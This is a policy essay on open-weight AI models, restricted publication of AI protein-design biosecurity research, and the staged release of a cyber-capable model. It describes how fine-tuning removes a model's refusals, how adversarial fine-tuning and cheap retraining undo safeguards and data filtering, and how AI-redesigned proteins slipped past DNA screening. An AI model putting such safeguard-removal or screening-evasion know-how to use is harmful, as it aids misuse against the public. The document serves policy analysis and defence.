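Most respondents favoured open weights, though many also described risks. Databricks, a cloud computing company, argued that open models would increase competition, research and economic growth. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than openness. OpenAI, which by then withheld the weights of its best language models, wrote that this had let it reduce risks it discovered only after release, often in ways that would have been impossible if the weights had been published.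 *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, warned against treating open weights just like open-source software. It also said that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. No model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could already find on the internet. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. But open weights let small organisations do AI research, let hospitals and banks use models without sending confidential data to another company, and let outsiders study safety problems. NTIA did not think the evidence showed either that restrictions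 were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence, agree on warning thresholds and keep the option of restricting later models.

The main weakness of this plan, which NTIA itself identified, was that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. A restriction could then stop only later releases. The agency's partial remedy was to monitor the leading closed models, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

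Aaronson mainly complains that NTIA hardly publicised the consultation, did not reply to the comments and left details of them out of its report. The last charge is slightly overstated, because NTIA did report that commenters generally agreed on how to compare risks, and it said that its findings drew largely on public feedback. But a commenter would have had trouble telling from the report whether any particular argument had changed anything.

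The respondents were also a poor guide to public opinion. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 23 per cent of 1,128 people supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent did not know. The word "powerful" may have put some people off. Even so, the contrast suggests that an open call for comments mostly attracts people who already use the technology.

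Good evidence was scarce for everyone in 2024, and secrecy was probably not the main obstacle to public judgement. NTIA cited publicly available research and reached roughly the conclusion that most commenters wanted. The public would be at a greater disadvantage if a confidential test showed that the next model was dangerous. NTIA never asked a representative group how strong the evidence should be before the government blocks a release.

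### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond existing tools and information. The best-known method for assessing this is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps.

Firefox's developers write the browser's code in public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

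| Step | Applied to the Firefox attacks |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A criminal reads a new fix, has a model work out which flaw it repairs, and attacks people who do not have the update yet |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Skilled hackers can already do this by hand, and some closed models may be able to |
| 3. Assess the existing defences | Browsers update automatically, and companies that host closed models can refuse the request or ban the user |
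| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 succeeded on six releases, for about $1,000 each |
| 5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Firefox's developers could ship updates sooner, or keep a fix private until the update is ready |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody knows how many criminals have the money but lack the skill, or how often a victim's other protections would stop the attack |

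The fourth step requires comparing the model with a human specialist. GLM-5.3 has changed little if a specialist would do the same job for $1,500 in an afternoon, but if the specialist would need $50,000 and three weeks, by which time most users would have the update, the model has made a new kind of crime practical. The fifth step is fairly reassuring here because the developers can close the gap themselves, but it would be much less reassuring for a biological weapon.

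Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to early 2024 was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They explained that experts kept talking past one another because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

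Assessing only marginal risk can also miss increases that build up over successive releases. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from open models already available. Suppose that each new model is 5 per cent more useful to an attacker than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, but after ten releases attackers have 63 per cent more help than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. A developer could guard against this build-up by also measuring its model's risk against what attackers could do at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

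### Irreversible release and its alternatives

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness has usually been good for software and for AI, but they argue that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They give particular weight to the fact that nobody can undo a release.

They then ask what people want from open weights and whether there is another way to get it. Researchers looking for flaws could have special access to a model on the developer's own computers, and companies could pay outsiders who report problems. For people who worry about a few companies controlling AI, Seger and colleagues suggest involving the public in the companies' decisions and sharing the profits more widely.

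These are good substitutes for some purposes. An auditor who can query a model without its usual safeguards and examine its internal workings learns much of what they could learn by downloading the weights. But the company can withdraw that access or refuse to renew it. Public participation in a company's decisions does not make anyone independent of the company either. In the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI have run, company staff made the final decisions.

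Customers who use a model through its developer's servers can lose access to it. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide after an order from the US Commerce Department (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected. Kapoor and colleagues count this spreading of decision-making power among the main benefits of open weights. Structured access replaces this benefit less well than it replaces the others.

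### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten companies hold similar models, that the models are too dangerous to publish, and that each company has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With twenty companies, it is about 64 per cent. Because of this effect, known as the unilateralist's curse, a company that thinks a release is safe should ask why the others have not gone ahead.

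The same arithmetic is the best reply to the case for secrecy. If one of the ten companies decides never to publish, the chance that one of the other nine does so is still 37 per cent. Its restraint lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, while its customers and outside researchers go without the weights. The two Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 to make essentially this point. Their release came soon after OpenAI, in August 2019, had cited other groups' restraint as evidence that coordination was difficult but possible, and it ended that restraint.

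Withholding a model's weights achieves less when others can cheaply replicate the model. GPT-2 cost $50,000 to replicate, but very few organisations can afford to train a leading model today. If only one company has a dangerous model, keeping it secret works until somebody catches up, and those months may be enough to repair software or stock medicines. The gap can be short, as it was when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Claude Mythos Preview on various cyber tests.

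A joint decision would address both arguments. If the ten companies released such models only when a majority agreed, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong release would be about 3 in a million. But real companies read the same research and face the same commercial pressure, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That lowers the 40 per cent figure somewhat and raises the 3 in a million a great deal. A majority can also block a useful release. A common rule, from a government or an agreement among companies, still seems better than leaving the decision to the least cautious holder.

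### Safeguards for open weights

A hosted model has several protections: the model can refuse a request, a separate program can screen the conversation, and the company can close the user's account. Only the first is built into the weights, and it is not hard to remove. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on suitable examples, can teach it to stop refusing and costs far less than training a model from scratch.

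Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on the kind of puzzle used in security competitions.

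Even after this treatment, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. An internal safety group reviewed the results, and OpenAI did not release the dangerous versions.

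Readers learn the method, the comparisons and the conclusion without seeing the training tasks, but the results are hard to interpret. Because o3 outscored most expert virologists on SecureBio's test, a model that does worse than o3 could still be dangerous. The comparison with other open models can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases, each only slightly more capable than the last.

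The worst case in the study was limited to what OpenAI's staff could produce in 2025. People who hold the weights can apply better training methods and tools for years to come, and the company can't undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore suggests deciding in advance what kinds of change should trigger a new evaluation, which could still warn defenders and inform the next release.

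Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this by removing documents about biological threats from the data before training. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker must already have it and needs much more effort to teach it to the model. The filtered models resisted extensive retraining on biological threats far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

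Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. It is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing one. A full list of what the developer removed would be an attention hazard, because it would point people to the dangerous material, but the developer could describe the method and publish the test results without releasing the list.

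### How far open models trail closed ones

The growing lag that Withers expected has not clearly appeared. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first five months of 2026. The four-month gap is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in hacking is wider. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's October figure was six to seven months.

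*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. If this is because public questions have leaked into training data, open models' published scores make the gap look somewhat smaller than it is.

By these figures, monitoring closed models, as NTIA proposed, would give four to ten months' warning. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but few legislatures could pass a law.

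Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finds that DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen series dominate worldwide use of open weights, while the leading American systems stay closed. The Chinese company Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that both models can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its business. American companies have released open models too, such as gpt-oss and Reflection AI's Beam.

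The American AI industry is divided over open weights. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending them, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which concedes that published weights "are beyond the original developer's control". Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights. According to *Responsibility follows control*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both kinds would face the same requirement, but a failed test would matter more to a developer that releases its weights, because it cannot fall back on monitoring its users.

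### Rules in the United States, the European Union and China

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing model weights. The Biden administration wrote export controls on weights, but Just Security points out that they applied only to closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the controls in May 2025. California's SB 53 applies to both open and closed models, but it does not let the state block a release.

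In July 2026, Uren (2026) was certain in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, it had not done so by mid-October, and Washington was relying instead on bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

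People also disagree about whether a government could enforce a ban. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that it could, because most people download weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the law can regulate both kinds of company. This is plausible for the largest models, which need a data centre, but less so for small ones. Mistral once released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A ban that holds for a year could still be worth having if defenders use that time to prepare.

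American courts might also object. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case they do.

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Developers of the most capable open-weight models therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Incident reporting may be hard for open developers because they cannot see how people use their models.

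China has supported open weights, but its government is reconsidering. CNAS (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release. In October the government announced draft export controls that could cover open-weight models.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a common approach in which how openly a model is released would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on how safe the developer has shown it to be. No government has adopted one. Since Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, Beijing's final rules may influence what people elsewhere can download more than any American or European law.

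## Restricted publication of research on AI-designed proteins

Biologists faced the problem that publication is irreversible before AI developers did, and their best-known attempt to restrict a paper failed. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had papers under review at Science and Nature. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Each laboratory had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for humans in such experiments.

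In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

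The main problem was that flu researchers and health officials in many countries had good reason to see the missing details, but nobody had a working system for sharing them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, store the material and answer requests quickly during an outbreak.

The law also created obstacles. American export rules exempt openly published research, but they can apply to research shared only with selected foreigners. If a federal agency held the details, people could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to Science.

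Experts also disagreed about the benefit. Supporters of publication said that knowing the mutations would help people who monitor bird flu recognise a dangerous strain, while doubters replied that most countries tested too few birds, too slowly, to use the list. The revised papers also made the danger look smaller, because Fouchier's ferrets had not died of the virus they caught through the air. But the board never established that the details were harmless, and no institution was ready to run the arrangement it had asked for.

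### The Paraphrase Project

Thirteen years later, a group led by Microsoft set up such an arrangement for a study of AI and proteins. To make a protein, laboratories often order the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers screen these orders with software that looks for similarities to the genes of known toxins and viruses. AI design tools can propose a version of a protein that has a different sequence but should fold into much the same shape. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft researchers found that screening software could miss dangerous proteins redesigned in this way.

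They treated the finding as security researchers treat a software flaw. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, recounts in *When AI Meets Biology* that the company spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on tests and fixes. It published only after suppliers had widely adopted the fixes. *The Paraphrase Project* summarises the results, which appeared in Science in October 2025.

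The researchers used computers to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. According to a news report, *Made-to-order bioweapons*, the software missed many of the designs, and one tool missed more than three-quarters. After the fix, the tools flagged an average of 97 per cent of the variants that software judged most likely to work. A later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, repeats the 97 per cent figure. Nobody made the toxins to test the software's judgement.

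A separate laboratory study tested the same approach with harmless proteins, and its results suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the updated screening. This makes the original flaw look less alarming, although design tools are improving.

The case meets most of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions under which disclosure helps defenders. A fix existed, and a few companies could install it on behalf of everyone. The fix is less complete than a software update, because a better screening tool does not affect orders sent to suppliers that do not screen.

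In July 2026 the team published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026), checking whether the software could still recognise the redesigned genes from short pieces alone. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The researchers warn that any screening based on similarity will stop working if AI becomes able to design functional proteins that look nothing like natural ones. Screening might then require software that predicts what a sequence does, and none is ready for use.

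Wittmann and colleagues identify the tools only by number. This keeps attackers from learning which one is weakest, but a DNA supplier choosing a tool cannot learn it from the paper either.

### How IBBIS controls access

Before publishing the first study, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to reveal. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. As a compromise, Microsoft published the paper with some supplementary materials and gave the hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit foundation in Geneva.

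IBBIS sorts what it holds into tiers by hazard. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, the middle ones contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the most important software. To get any of it, a researcher goes through several steps:

1. The researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their institution and what they intend to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
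3. A successful applicant signs an agreement suited to the request, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. IBBIS releases the data or code.

The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and for running the scheme permanently. Microsoft believes Science was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to handle an information hazard.

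Unlike the bird flu board, the scheme has a standing body with money and a procedure. It also had an easier job, because the companies that most needed the details of the screening flaw already had them from helping to fix it. A slow decision by the committee would therefore mostly delay academic research, whereas with bird flu it could have left a health ministry without information during an outbreak.

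Declassification may be harder than it sounds, because "when risks subside" sets no specific date and better design tools could make old data more useful to an attacker. A partial remedy would be to require the committee to review each tier every few years and publish its reasons for keeping anything secret.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, took a different approach with Evo 2, an AI model that learned to predict DNA sequences as a language model predicts text. The institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced that the developers were sharing the model's weights, code and training data. The data came from more than 128,000 genomes, but the developers had left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Deep Ignorance* tested the same safeguard in language models.

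Scientific American reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models of this kind to design new viruses that kill bacteria, which could lead to new antimicrobial drugs. So it matters a good deal whether leaving human viruses out of the training data prevents such models from designing working human viruses.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the omission weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. But the model's weights and the genomes of many human viruses are public, so a user can try to improve those predictions by training the model on the genomes its developers left out.

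In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained a mid-sized version of Evo 2 on 110 virus genomes. They tested it on 12 viruses it had not been trained on, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next letter of a sequence. Median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. However, retraining the model on viruses that infect bacteria had already lowered it to 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained versions was not statistically significant.

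A second test measured how well the models could predict which mutations help the Covid virus escape antibodies. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing. The retrained version scored 0.59, well below the 0.8 scored by EVEscape, a specialised tool. Retraining thus recovered a little of this ability, but a person with bad intentions would have done better with EVEscape. Black and colleagues tested only predictions and did not ask the model to design anything.

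*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* used a broader set of tests and reached a more pessimistic result. In some cases a model quickly recovered the excluded knowledge, and some useful signals may already have been in the released model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes the work for general readers.

None of these studies could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in October for models that learn from proteins instead, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they trained versions with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

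Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models got only about 36 per cent of that improvement (the plausible range is 13 to 60 per cent), but 99 per cent of the corresponding improvement for other proteins. The effect was uneven across virus families, and in the largest model the researchers could be confident for only one family that filtering had made the mutation predictions worse.

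The filtering was also cheap to undo, since retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* study's language models for less than $100.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them. That seems right. Black and colleagues worry that weakening models on viruses could hold back vaccine research, but a vaccine laboratory with the data can restore the ability for the same $80 as an attacker.

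### Proposals for tiers of biological data

If attackers need the missing data to undo filtering, governments could try to control that data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. They say more than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

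| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
| 2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
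| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, using a system called OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model inside such a system would need much more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it so that small laboratories are not shut out. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

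The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped the retraining of Evo 2, which used genomes that were already public. The levels could still protect data from future experiments that measure how a virus's genes affect its behaviour, which are expensive to run. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that this is the data AI most needs to design something dangerous. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses survive and spread from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if this approach keeps working. Maiwald and Oliver Crook, another Oxford researcher, helped to write both this proposal and the two retraining studies that provide evidence for it.

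Other proposals in 2026 would manage access to AI tools and biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) would apply the tiers to the AI tools, which would also make it possible to oversee how people use them. Evo 2's developers gave up that option when they published the model's weights. Judd (2026) argued in April that the US government should build a shared access system for biological data, because controls would let agencies open up data that they could not otherwise combine safely. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is planning managed access for its own data platform and can build on legal agreements that it needs anyway to protect its partners' commercial data.

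These are recommendations and private arrangements, and researchers have not agreed on how much they should cover. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, calls it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend much further into biology. A narrow rule would affect, say, a few hundred virology laboratories, while a broad one could affect most of the field.

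### Who oversees the gatekeepers

Some of the demands in the data proposal come from experience with the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, where committees of agency employees decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that the committees take months, that some refusals seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an independent Pathogen Data Board, clear written rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to someone neutral.

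IBBIS meets only part of that standard. The endowment gives it some independence, because it does not depend on Microsoft renewing a grant every year. But Microsoft's description of the scheme includes neither a deadline for decisions nor a right of appeal. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS also co-authored both screening studies, and IBBIS controls access to the restricted data from both. A scientist who suspects a mistake therefore has to apply for the data to an organisation with a stake in the results. The committee may well handle requests fairly, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

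IBBIS is a private foundation in Switzerland, so the American Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. This removes one of the obstacles of 2012, but it also means that rejected applicants cannot use the Act to find out why they were rejected. Microsoft announced what kind of material it was withholding and who would hold it, which meets part of Thompson's test for a legitimate secret. However, Microsoft, IBBIS and the journal's editors agreed the terms without the approval of any legislature.

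Some other arrangements are less formal. Black and colleagues removed details of their methods from the Evo 2 paper because of information hazards. They offer the code on "reasonable request" and decide themselves who may have it. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for fuller use of its models in biology, and OpenAI, which sells the models, also judges the applicants.

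IBBIS could answer much of the criticism without releasing any sequences. It could publish how many people applied for access each year, how many it refused and why, and let someone unconnected to the studies hear appeals.

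## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else could use it. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The early access gave defenders a head start, as Microsoft had done with the DNA-screening flaw, but on a much larger scale.

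### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, published a 244-page model card on its abilities and risks, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that encodes and decodes video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

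Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations would have access. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European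 Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

### Who can use Mythos models now

Anthropic has since replaced the preview several times. The current version is Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, released in November, which the company offers only to vetted users in security and the life sciences. (An earlier version, Mythos 5, went offline for a time after a US government order that also covered the public model Claude Fable 5.)

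For security work, applicants go through the Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes its three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before |
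| Red Team | The above, plus authorised mock attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems, transfers between banks and other safety-critical systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including the existing Glasswing members |

Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply for the Defense tier, according to Anthropic's support page.

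Everyone else can use the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another option for some business customers, a service opened in August in which the model scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers cannot prompt the model, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic now mainly restricts the use of its models without safeguards.

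### The case for defenders first

Once people have installed a patch, someone who gets hold of the model later cannot use that flaw against them. Giving the people who write patches early access to the model can therefore provide lasting protection. It also makes sense to start with the largest software makers, since one fix to a widely used browser protects hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic thought it had little time because it expected other companies to build similar models soon. In its progress report of 22 May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

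Shevlane and Dafoe set out conditions under which disclosure favours defenders. For Claude Mythos Preview, the doubtful condition is that the remedy has to reach everyone quickly and cheaply.

### The figures for May 2026

The May report gave the first evidence on this. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

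Anthropic passed some of these flaws to six outside security firms, which tried to reproduce each one. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated most serious. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but only 62.4 per cent as both real and of high or critical severity, so the model's severity ratings were often too high.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security project, preserved part of the May version on its mailing list. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the number of confirmed flaws.

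| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real on review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

By May, maintainers had patched about one in 16 reported flaws. The rate was higher for serious flaws, of which they had patched 75 of 530, or 14 per cent.

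Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, said in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, which leaves out the slowest cases.

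### How long the flaws must stay secret

By convention, security researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it. If a patch comes out sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, notes that Anthropic's policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions.

The November figures suggest that 90 days is too short for much open-source software. By then, all 1,596 flaws counted in May had been reported at least 164 days earlier. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to those flaws, which is very unlikely, 967 of them (61 per cent) would still have had no known patch. The true share could be somewhat lower, because some reports turned out to be duplicates and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But under a strict 90-day rule, attackers would probably have learned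 about hundreds of unrepaired flaws.

The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws also grew between the two dates, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace of patching, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear. These figures are a rough guide at best, because 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without outside review and some will be false alarms that need no patch.

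Organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it fix flaws much faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Customers who used an older Claude model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Details of a flaw may need to stay secret for only a few weeks if it is in Firefox, but for a year or more if it is in a small volunteer project. Users also need time to install a patch after the maintainer releases it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched on release, even if no one has installed the patch.

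None of this justifies hiding the totals, because knowing that maintainers have patched 12 per cent of reported flaws does not tell an attacker which programs contain the rest. Anthropic publishes the totals, along with cryptographic commitments that will let outsiders check the details of the undisclosed flaws when they come out.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Anthropic's agreements with its partners at first limited what the partners could tell others about their findings. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected in a letter to the company. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, he wrote.

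An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the outset. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms so that the partners could share important information, including with people outside the project.

The partners' request was understandable, since no company wants others to discuss flaws in its systems before it has fixed them. But organisations use much of the same software. For coordinated disclosure to work, a bank that finds a flaw in a program hospitals also run must be able to warn the people who can do something about it, who include the program's maintainer and sometimes the hospitals.

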